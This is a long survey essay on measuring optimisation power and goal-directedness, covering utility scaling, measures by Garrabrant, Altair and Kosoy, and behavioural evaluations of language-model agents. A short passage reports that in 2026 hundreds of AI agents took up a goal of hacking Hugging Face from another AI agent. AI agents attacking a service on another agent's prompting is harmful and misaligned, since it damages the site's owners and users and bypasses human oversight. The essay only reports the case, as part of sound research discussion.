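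The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves every choice unchanged, so the utilities 0, 1 and 1.1 could equally well be 50, 150 and 160. On the second scale the middle outcome has three times the utility of the worst, but that ratio is meaningless because it depends on the scale. On both scales, the step from worst to middle is ten times the step from middle to best. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore treats any measure that uses utilities as flawed if its score changes when only the scale changes.

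The numbers also describe only how the agent chooses between gambles. Ben may think a coffee is nearly as good as anything $2 could buy, or he may dislike risk. Either would lead to a utility of 0.9, so calling the number a measure of "how much better" requires an assumption that is not part of the theorem.

### Measuring optimisation with utilities

A measure in bits that used utilities might avoid the problem with the gamble. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed linking bits to utilities through a code in which better outcomes have shorter descriptions. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising expected description length. But the saving in bits is then just the difference in utility, so it depends on the scale chosen for utility. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.1, the descriptions of the worst and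 middle outcomes are about 2.4 and 1.4 bits long, a saving of 1 bit. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the agent's preferences, but the lengths become about 3.3 and 1.3 bits and the saving doubles to 2.

A commenter suggested that the scale might be meaningful after all, because real agents do not always take the best option but choose better options more often than worse ones. The scale could show how large a difference between options has to be before an agent acts on it. Nobody in the discussion could say how to find that scale.

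Another attempt measures utility from the worst outcome and bases the score on the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Changing the scale does not affect this share. In the example, however, the middle outcome scores 0 bits, because the worst outcome contributes nothing and the other two supply all the expected utility. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the score to almost 1 bit. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reject the formula because impossible outcomes should not matter. They say the added outcome lowers the score, but under their formula it raises the score towards Yudkowsky's original one.

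Alex Altair, another optimisation researcher, tried dividing the change in expected utility by the size of the initial expected utility. The safe action then scores 0.499/0.501, or nearly 1. Adding 100 to every utility reduces this to about 0.005, so the formula fails too.

In 2023 mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed seven things they wanted from a measure:

1. *Continuity*: small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
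2. *Invariance under positive scaling*: multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. *Invariance under translation*: so does adding the same number to all of them.
4. *Zero for unchanged expected utility*: an action that does no better or worse than the baseline scores 0.
5. *Strict monotonicity*: higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. *Convex-linearity*: if an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the score is the average of the two actions' scores.
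7. *Interesting and not weird*: the measure should offer some insight that expected utility does not, without odd behaviour such as sensitivity to impossible outcomes.

They proved that the first six conditions force an action's score to be its gain in expected utility over the baseline, multiplied by some positive number. The sixth condition makes the score an average of numbers attached to single outcomes, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The fifth requires these averages to rank all actions exactly as expected utility does. According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two sets of numbers that rank every gamble identically can differ only in their zero and their unit. The fourth condition sets the zero at the expected utility of the baseline, so only the unit is left to choose.

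That leaves the unit open. The unit may depend on the baseline and the utilities, and a clever choice might still produce something interesting. The introduction to their essay presents the result as proof that the seven conditions conflict, but they later call it "moderately strong evidence", which is more accurate. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had already suggested one unit, the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which measures how widely results vary. The safe action then gains about 1.0 standard deviations and the gamble about 0.1. This unit is easy to interpret, but it can't be used when the baseline result is certain, because the standard deviation is then zero. For any one agent and baseline, it also still ranks actions exactly as expected utility does.

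It is also unclear whether a measure of optimisation should follow expected utility. Another commenter imagined someone who wants to maximise income and could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so under strict monotonicity the robbery must score lower, although it may be much harder to pull off. One reply was that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit. The disagreement is over whether the score should measure how hard a result was to achieve or how desirable it is, and one number cannot measure both.

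### Garrabrant's least disturbance

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity. His measure starts with the "disturbance" an action causes, meaning how far it moves the probabilities of outcomes from the baseline, for better or worse. The score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. An agent that causes a large disturbance for a small gain therefore gets credit only for the disturbance the gain required. If expected utility falls, Garrabrant's score is 0. To cover losses, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added a negative score, whose size is the smallest disturbance needed to get back to a position as good as the starting one.

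Garrabrant's proposal measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For each outcome, the divergence takes the logarithm of the probability under the first distribution divided by the probability under the second, then averages the results using the first distribution's probabilities. The answer depends on which distribution comes first. If an agent raises a 50% chance of success to 90%, the score is about 0.74 bits with the baseline first, as in the published formula, and 0.53 bits with the baseline second. The second version has a clear advantage when an agent raises a 50% chance to certainty, because it gives a score of 1 bit, as Yudkowsky's measure does, while the published version gives an infinite score.

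With the published formula, the smallest shift in the baseline probabilities that matches the safe action leaves the middle outcome at 49%, cuts the worst to about 5% and raises the best to about 46%. Matching the gamble takes only a tiny shift, because the gamble's expected utility is barely above that of doing nothing.

| Measure | Certain middle outcome | Even gamble on worst and best |
|---|---|---|
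| Yudkowsky's optimisation power | 1 bit | 3.3 bits |
| Gain in expected utility | 0.499 | 0.049 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | 1.7 bits | 0.007 bits |

The drawback is that an action's score is no longer the average of scores for its possible outcomes. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between a 50% chance of success, which scores 0 bits, and a 90% chance, which scores 0.74, its overall chance of success is 70%. The two scores average 0.37 bits, but the measure gives 0.13. Whether this matters depends on how closely one wants optimisation to resemble Shannon's information, where every event has its own number of bits.

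### Altair's case for the ranking alone

Altair later concluded that the search for utilities was a mistake. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, he defines optimisation as a system's state improving over time by some criterion, which need only be an ordering. He avoids calling it a preference ordering because the system may contain nothing that prefers anything. In one of his examples, space probes land on a foggy planet and roll to the bottoms of craters. The ordering ranks lower positions as better, so the probes' state improves without anyone choosing between gambles. He thinks utilities are for agents that must decide between uncertain results, while optimisation is a broader category that also includes natural selection.

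Altair measures improvement from a starting point by scoring each state as Yudkowsky does and then subtracting the score of the starting state. For three fair coins, where more heads are better, the states with zero, one, two and three heads score 0, 0.19, 1 and 3 bits before the subtraction. Going from one head to two is therefore an improvement of about 0.8 bits, and going from two to three is one of 2 bits. Altair compares this with voltage, where only the difference between two points has a physical meaning. The subtraction also removes an oddity of the original score, which gives one bit to a state in the middle of the ranking.

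This answers the objection about the gamble only for results that have already happened. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) compares an agent that has an even chance of the best and third-best states with one that has a 99% chance of the second best and a 1% chance of the fourth. Ranking the four states is not enough to determine which agent optimises more. Averaging the bits gives an answer, but it treats the bits as utilities, so someone who rejects utilities would still be using them, with values set by the baseline probabilities. If the four states are equally likely under the baseline, the first agent averages 1.2 bits and the second 1.0. If their baseline probabilities, from best to worst, are 10%, 1%, 44% and 45%, the first agent averages 2.1 bits and the second 3.2.

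Paths through time cause a similar difficulty. Under a rule that every day must be at least as good as the last, a family renovating its kitchen would not count as optimising, because it spends a month without one. Averaging over the whole period requires numbers, whereas a ranking can only compare particular days, such as the worst, median or best, and each choice favours a different sort of agent. One reply is to judge only the final state, since whatever mattered along the way should have left a trace in it, but someone still has to decide when to look. Altair's definition can therefore identify improvement but needs further choices to measure it. Dovetail's page on the approach, *Order-theoretic optimization*, acknowledges that comparing how strongly two paths optimise usually takes more than an ordering, such as probabilities or even utilities.

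### Outcomes that cannot be ranked

Altair requires that any two states be comparable, because otherwise we couldn't tell whether to credit a system for reaching a state better than a given one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition imposes the same requirement, and many philosophers doubt that real values meet it.

The main reason to think that one option can be neither better than, worse than nor equal to another is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both used. In one of Chang's examples, a person finds a cup of coffee neither better nor worse than a cup of tea. If the two were equally good, a slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea, being better than the original, would also be better than the coffee. The person may well deny this, in which case the coffee and the original tea are not equally good either. Raz concluded that such options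 are incomparable. Chang holds that they are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". John Broome, an economist and philosopher, prefers to say that "better" is vague, so that in such cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better.

All three views have much the same effect on a measure of optimisation. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, and an agent achieves the second best, which is incomparable with one of the others. Two outcomes (the best and the one achieved) are definitely at least as good as the one achieved, so the score is 2 bits. If the incomparable outcome also counts, there are three, and the score is about 1.4 bits. Yudkowsky's definition didn't need to distinguish "at least as good" from "not worse" because the two are equivalent in a complete ranking.

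The gap widens when outcomes differ in several respects. Suppose cars are rated from 1 to 10 for speed and for safety, with all 100 combinations equally likely and no agreed way to trade one against the other. For a car rated 8 on both, nine combinations, including its own, are at least as good on both, and 28 are better on one and worse on the other. The car's score could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.5 bits, depending on how many of those 28 count as at least as good overall.

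Utilities are still useful when preferences are incomplete. The mathematician Robert Aumann, who thought completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, showed in 1962 that much of utility theory holds without it. There is still a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to any gamble the agent prefers, but a gamble can now have a higher expected utility without being preferred. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later showed that a family of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, with one gamble at least as good as another exactly when every function in the family gives it at least as high an expected utility. A measure built on such a family would give a range of scores, which seems appropriate if the values themselves don't settle which outcome is better.

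### Rankings that go in circles

The philosopher Larry Temkin has also questioned transitivity. Most people would say that a period of terrible pain is less bad than a slightly milder pain that lasts several times as long. Repeating this comparison many times leads from torture, through ever milder and longer pains, to something like a monthly mosquito bite over an immensely long life. If "worse" is transitive, the mosquito bites are worse than the torture, which hardly anyone believes. Temkin explains this by arguing that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration matters much more when comparing two similar pains than when comparing agony with a nuisance.

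Yudkowsky's measure requires a consistent ranking, and circles like this show why. If B is better than A, C better than B, and A better than C, each has exactly one outcome above it, so with equal baseline probabilities they all score 0.58 bits. An agent could go round the circle forever, improving its outcome at every step, without changing its score.

Broome answers that transitivity is part of the meaning of words such as "better", as it is of "taller". Anyone whose judgements form a circle has therefore made a mistake, and he suspects it lies in the judgements about immensely long times or large numbers, which people are bad at imagining. Some apparent circles also come from describing the options too coarsely. In an example from *Weighing Goods* (1991), Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because heights frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing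 bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying behind would be cowardly. Broome points out that staying at home after turning down the mountains may be a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. If the two are counted as different outcomes, Maurice's preferences don't form a circle.

This works well for Maurice but is less satisfying for the pains, which are already fully described. Broome may be right about the word "better", but even if we know that some step must be wrong, we can't rank the pains without knowing which step it is.

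Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has a circle with only four steps. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) presents several such results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them can be illustrated as follows, with welfare as a number and lives above 0 worth living:

1. Start with 1,000 people at a welfare of 100. Raise them to 101 and add a million people at 1. Everyone's life is worth living and nobody is worse off, so this is no worse.
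2. Give everyone a welfare of 2 instead. Total welfare nearly doubles and there is perfect equality, so this is at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to 3, which is clearly better.
4. Compare the result with the original 1,000. Many people think that a population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

The first three judgements imply that the final population is better than the original, which contradicts the fourth. Eckersley, who was concerned with machines that make decisions about human lives, thought it irresponsible to drop one of these judgements while people disagree so much about which one to drop. He suggested leaving some comparisons open, or attaching probabilities to them. He also proved that at least two of the comparisons must be uncertain, because if the first three judgements stand, transitivity already implies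 the answer to the fourth.

### Comparing progress towards different goals

A complete and transitive ranking, even one with utilities attached, applies to only one standard at a time. Ann's utilities for $0, $1 and $2 were 0, 1 and 10, and Ben's were 0, 9 and 10. If each goes from $0 to $1, Ben appears to gain nine times as much as Ann. But Ann's choices fit utilities of 0, 100 and 1,000 equally well, and on that scale she appears to gain about eleven times as much as Ben.

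A common remedy is to rescale everyone's utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. This assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to each person, and the result depends on which outcomes are listed. If the list included a prize of $1 million, which Ann valued at 10,000 on her original scale, the rescaled value of her first dollar would fall from a tenth to a ten-thousandth. Some utilities have no worst value. For example, forecasters often score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, which has no lower limit. Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward limits each environment's contribution but does not show that a reward of 0.5 represents the same achievement in two different environments.

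Bits look more promising, since they need no common unit of utility, but a critic in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a different problem. Suppose two agents are identical except that one has an easy goal and the other a nearly impossible one. A measure could rate them equally, or it could rate the one that succeeds higher. The critic concluded that only agents with the same utility function can be compared. A defender of such measures agreed that comparisons across goals can be unfair, but said a measure may still be useful for a single goal. Both ratings seem right, for different purposes. Equal ratings reflect what the agents could do with any goal, which requires testing each of them on many, while a higher rating for the successful agent reflects what each achieved with the goal it had.

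### Whose standard counts

Psychologists have given several answers to who decides what counts as better. In an earlier definition from Legg and Hutter's collection, Sternberg described "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever a person wants from life within their society and culture, whether good grades or a career in basketball. Howard Gardner's definition refers to solving problems or creating products "that are valued within one or more cultural settings", so the culture decides. In his later work on adaptive intelligence, Sternberg made the common good the standard. He imagines someone who devises an industrial process that earns money for their employer and a promotion for themselves, but pollutes the environment. This person has acted intelligently by their own standard, at least in the short term, but not by Sternberg's later one.

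We can calculate optimisation power under either standard. If the process leads to the best of eight equally likely outcomes for its inventor and the worst for the neighbours, it scores 3 bits on the inventor's ranking and 0 on the neighbours'. Both scores are correct, so more exact arithmetic would not settle which ranking to use. Whether intelligence should include choosing good ends is a separate question, since an observer can measure how well someone meets a standard without endorsing it.

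Each choice of who sets the standard has a drawback. If a culture sets it, a composer whose work nobody values becomes more intelligent when tastes change, possibly long after death. If the agent sets it, it may change over time. Someone who trains for ten years as a pianist and then decides that gardening would have been a better life has done well by the earlier standard and badly by the later one. An outsider's ranking avoids that problem and puts every agent on the same scale, but it may measure their progress towards goals they never had.

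## How to tell what a system's goal is

To judge an agent by its own goal, an observer first has to identify that goal, usually by watching what the agent does. This can easily become circular. A coin that always lands heads succeeds perfectly at landing heads, and a chess program that moves at random succeeds perfectly at making whatever moves it makes. For any policy, someone can define a reward that stays at 1 while the agent follows the policy and drops to 0 if it does anything else. If such goals count, every system succeeds completely and a means-end definition of intelligence excludes nothing.

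### Fixed paths and fixed ends

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. With nothing in the way, Romeo moves towards Juliet as directly as the filings move towards the magnet. If someone puts a card in front of the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or goes round it. James concluded that the filings' path is fixed, whereas with Romeo "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

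Köhler's detour experiments test for the same difference, and his hens at the wire behaved rather like the filings. A thermostat falls somewhere in between. It keeps a room at 20 degrees whether the cold comes from a winter night or an open window, but if the heater breaks, the thermostat has no other way to warm the room.

### Goals as a way of predicting

In such cases, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed taking the "intentional stance" towards a system, which means predicting its behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The stance is justified to the extent that the predictions succeed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Describing the bear this way helps people anticipate what it might do as the climate changes, even if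 they know nothing about its brain.

McCarthy's definition of intelligence refers to achieving goals but doesn't explain what it is to have one. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used Dennett's idea to complete it. According to Matuschak's summary, *Rich Sutton*, Sutton wrote in 2016 that a system is goal-seeking if we understand it more usefully through its outcomes than its mechanisms. For example, the resident of a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to maintain a temperature, while someone repairing it does better to think about the switch and wiring. Sutton kept this account in a 2020 paper, and mkschleg's notes, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, describe the goal as depending on the observer's stance towards the system.

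One objection is that intelligence then depends on the observer. If a system has a goal whenever it is useful to describe it as having one, the thermostat has a goal for the resident but not for the repairer. The same could be true of people. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human the way we predict a machine, from the movements of the parts, without considering what the human wants.

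The reply is that the usefulness of a description depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power, but not on the observer's opinion. The resident and the repairer can agree about what the thermostat will do, and anyone can check which description gives a person with given information better predictions. Even a mind that could follow every neuron in Romeo's brain could notice that "he wants to reach Juliet" predicts where he will end up with far less calculation. This is a good reply, but it means that a formal measure must specify the observer, much as a measure of optimisation power must specify a baseline.

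Some people object that software cannot have goals and that the goal always belongs to the human operator. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) agrees about calculators and compilers but considers this view increasingly unhelpful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They got that goal from another AI agent, not from a human.

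### Paying for a goal in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky gave a more exact test of when a goal is useful for describing events. Suppose one person sends another a message describing a series of events. The sender may begin by stating what some mind wants and how powerful it is, which makes the message longer. This is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the events by more than it adds. Yudkowsky also requires that no other description do as well without mentioning a goal.

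In a made-up example of the calculation, it takes 15 bits to say that there is a mind with a goal, 5 bits to say how reliably it succeeds, and 5 bits to say that events follow a mechanical rule. The details of the goal or the rule take extra bits.

Suppose a car's trips can end in any of 1,024 city blocks, but it goes to the airport every time. Without a stated goal, reporting where each trip ended takes 10 bits. Stating the goal takes 30 bits, 10 of which name the airport's block. If the stated reliability is 90%, each arrival then takes only 0.15 bits to report. After three trips, the message takes 30.5 bits with the goal and 30 without it. From the fourth trip on, the message with the goal is shorter.

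A mechanical rule could instead list the car's turns. With ten junctions and three exits at each, the list takes about 16 bits. One list is enough if the car always starts from the same place, but every trip needs a new list if the starting place changes each time.

| Events | Reported one by one | With a mechanical rule | With a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 coin tosses without a pattern | 30 bits | 35 bits | 50 bits |
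| 30 heads in a row | 30 bits | 6 bits | 21 bits |
| 5 trips to the airport from the same place | 50 bits | 21 bits | 31 bits |
| 5 trips to the airport from different places | 50 bits | 84 bits | 31 bits |

Only the last case justifies attributing a goal. Attributing a goal to the tosses without a pattern doesn't shorten their description, because specifying the desired string takes as many bits as reporting it. A goal does shorten the description of the thirty heads, but "it always lands heads" is shorter still. A car that repeats one route is like the filings, and a car that reaches the airport from any starting point is like Romeo.

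Yudkowsky compares inferring a system's goal to running a business, where revenue has to exceed costs. An observer uses some of the evidence to establish that there is an optimiser, some to identify its target and some to estimate its power. The resulting hypothesis has to explain or predict more than the evidence used to form it. Attributing a goal is most useful for systems like Deep Blue, whose wins are easier to predict than its moves.

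### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy built a measure of intelligence on a similar comparison. It applies to a policy and requires no goal in advance. For any candidate goal and set of beliefs, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy, according to that goal and those beliefs.
2. Subtract the length of the shortest description of the goal.
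3. Subtract a charge for the beliefs, which is their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a universal prior that gives simpler worlds more weight.

The policy's score is the highest result that any choice of goal and beliefs can produce. Suppose a delivery robot's goal takes 200 bits to state and its beliefs take 100, while any program that delivers as well is at least 5,000 bits long. The robot then scores at least 5,000 − 300 = 4,700 bits. The contrived goal of doing exactly what the robot does would justify its behaviour equally well, but that goal takes about 5,000 bits to state, so it would give a score of about zero. Contrived beliefs, such as the belief that any departure from the policy leads to disaster, also take many bits to state. A machine that always presses the same button scores about zero, because a very short program does the same.

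If only program length counted, a perfect chess program would get a low score, because it needs little more than the rules and an instruction to search every continuation. Yet no computer could finish that search. Kosoy's original version therefore also counts the computing time and memory needed to prepare the policy and to run it. It uses the logarithm of the time, so that searching through all strings of *n* bits adds about as much to the total as storing *n* bits. Kosoy later realised that a version that leaves out time and memory also makes sense, because the universal prior is itself uncomputable, and acting well under it can require more than any short program can provide.

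Kosoy's measure combines optimisation power with Legg and Hutter's measure, both described in earlier sections. For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, it is essentially optimisation power, with the policy as the outcome and a baseline in which each additional bit of program length halves a policy's probability. A policy drawn from this baseline would do as well as the robot's about once in 2^5,000 tries. That is 5,000 bits of optimisation power, from which Kosoy subtracts 300. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, it judges a policy by its expected success across computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. But it doesn't require the agent to pursue an external reward, and it allows the agent to have other beliefs, subject to a penalty.

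Kosoy's measure also depends less on the reference machine than universal intelligence does. On Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine, an AIXI that does nothing has the highest universal intelligence. Under Kosoy's measure it would score close to zero, because "do nothing" is a short program. Changing the machine can shift any score under Kosoy's measure by only a limited number of bits, although that is enough to reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores.

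Nobody can calculate the exact score in the version that doesn't penalize computing, for the same reason that nobody can calculate universal intelligence. A high score also doesn't identify a single goal, because the same policy can be best for two different goals. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy scores high enough, pursuing any of the goals that explain its score would lead to nearly equivalent behaviour. She thinks her formal statement of this is probably false but that some other version may be true.

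### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

More practical measures start from a short list of possible goals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, introduce theirs with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese equally likely on either side. The steps are as follows:

1. Choose a utility function, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
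2. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it. This allows for an agent that pursues the goal imperfectly.
3. Select whichever of these policies best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Calculate how much better it predicts than the assumption that the mouse chooses at random.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log loss of 0.72 bits per choice, compared with 1 bit for assuming the mouse chooses at random. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number does not change the score.

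MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a target beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it off course. Measured goal-directedness fell as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, because more policies then did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. But when a program searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent was heading for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its movements better than the official one did.

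The search for a utility function can again become circular. If the function may depend on the agent's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the researcher restrict goals to other variables, such as the agent's position. They say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The restriction avoids this problem, but a researcher who leaves out the variable the agent cares about may find no goal at all.

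*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one case, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to seek it as any other. This is not a serious problem, because the formula gives every behaviour a score of zero here, and MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. In another case, two mice compete for the cheese, and one moves away from it. That mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, an observer must model what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

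Their most persuasive objection concerns how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Researchers can test some of these possibilities by replacing the cheese with something else, but they can always describe the goal in more detail than they have tested. The score therefore depends on which goals they consider. That seems tolerable for predicting the mouse, but less so for predicting what an AI system will do in a situation nobody has tried.

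Interventions help with new situations. Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently, which is close to James's test. MacDermott and colleagues note that this method gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label some variables by hand. They suggest that combining the approaches might distinguish real goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour seen so far.

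Even knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict its choices, as Bellot and colleagues proved with the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works on ordinary patients, and its goal is to choose the more successful one. It then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The AI may believe that the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%, or that the first succeeds in 80% and the second in 40%. Both beliefs fit everything it has seen and done, but they lead it to choose different treatments. Observers can sometimes rule out a choice, especially if that blood pressure was common among the earlier patients, but here they can't rule out either.

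Observers are often unsure of both a language model's goal and its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that many attributions of goals and beliefs may then predict the same behaviour, and that there may be no fact about which is correct. *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* suggests avoiding the problem by measuring intelligence before looking for a goal. An agent would count as intelligent if it tended to acquire things that help with almost any goal, such as energy. Its goals would be whatever distinguishes it from equally intelligent agents. But an agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would score badly however efficiently it pursued that goal.

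### Whether language models pursue the goals they are given

When a prompt states a goal, researchers can ask how far the model pursues it. Poor results may mean that the model is not trying or that it is not able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by defining goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

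One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave a slightly different reading each time. To estimate the height each model's measuring ability allowed, the researchers gave it the measuring task by itself, then simulated the towers it would have built with equally good measurements. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm, and the model's actual towers 16 cm, its score would be 0.5.

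"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests of how fully eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic used their abilities toward a given goal. In these tests, run in March and April 2025, most models did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring out its full abilities. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property. However, developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be balancing the stated goal against brevity.

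The plans that models write provide another kind of evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 plans from games of Risk, a board game about conquering territory. The final objective appeared explicitly in 58.5% of Gemini's plans, compared with 3.1% of Claude's, 1.4% of Kimi's and 0.4% of GPT-5.1's. Across all the models, they gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when the plan mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. This is weak evidence that keeping track of the goal helps, because most of the mentions came from Gemini, and its plans mentioned the objective more often when it already held more territory.

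Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside a model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a target square in grids with walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly affect its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

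They then trained small programs, called probes, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been mistakes about where things were. Some of these matches could be coincidence, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid. The researchers also did not show that the model acts on this picture. When they altered the internal activity at a single layer near the points where the probes had read it, the model's choices did not change.

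Models may also be given no goal and have to choose their own. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The people explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or performed surprisingly badly. Copies of the same model behaved much alike. An observer who guesses a model's goal by imagining what a person would want in its place may therefore be wrong.

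## Separating intelligence from wealth, power and brute force

An agent may reach its goals because it is clever, but also because it is rich, strong or well connected, or because it can try every option. A means-end definition based only on success seems to count all of these as intelligence.

### A gift of a billion dollars

The objection has three premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
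2. A gift of a billion dollars greatly increases a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
3. The gift does not make the person more intelligent.

If the second and third premises are true, the first must be false. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* uses the argument against Legg and Hutter's informal definition, and adds that physical strength, charisma and powerful friends cause the same problem. The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar point in 2008 about Yudkowsky's concept of optimisation power, asking what distinguished it from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals.

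Hardly anyone disputes the third premise. The recipient could become more intelligent by spending the money on courses, but the money would have increased her ability to reach goals long before she finished the courses. One reply to Hanson was that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, since someone who buys a phone benefits from the work of its engineers without being able to design one. This explains why money helps, but the engineers are still the ones who have the intelligence.

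Judging intelligence by goals achieved can also underrate an agent that lacks power. A brilliant AI with no network connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to cannot affect the world, but disconnecting it does not make it less intelligent.

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. In his view, power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The Stalin example is weaker than it looks, because the definition requires success in a wide range of environments, and his orders would have achieved little in a country where he held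 no office. His rise to power is better evidence of ability, though one career is not enough to tell how much of his success was luck.

### Whether money belongs to the environment

In the discussion of the billion-dollar argument, a defender of Legg and Hutter rejected the second premise. Having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world, not about the agent, so being given the money only changes which environment the person is in. Legg and Hutter's formula scores a policy, which is a way of choosing actions, and nothing else carries over from one environment to the next. Suppose two people follow the same policy and only one of them is rich. The formula scores that policy both in environments where the agent starts rich and in environments where it starts with nothing, so both people get the same score.

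This is a good defence of the formula but a weaker one of the informal definition. The essayist replied that a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job and any country, at any time from 1900 to 2020, which is a wide range in the ordinary sense. Knowing when each US president was born and died helps in fewer situations, yet people often count such knowledge as part of intelligence. The essayist also saw no obvious reason to count strength or charisma as part of the environment, since they depend on a person's body just as reasoning does. The defender answered that the formula evaluates algorithms, which can have social skills but not physical strength.

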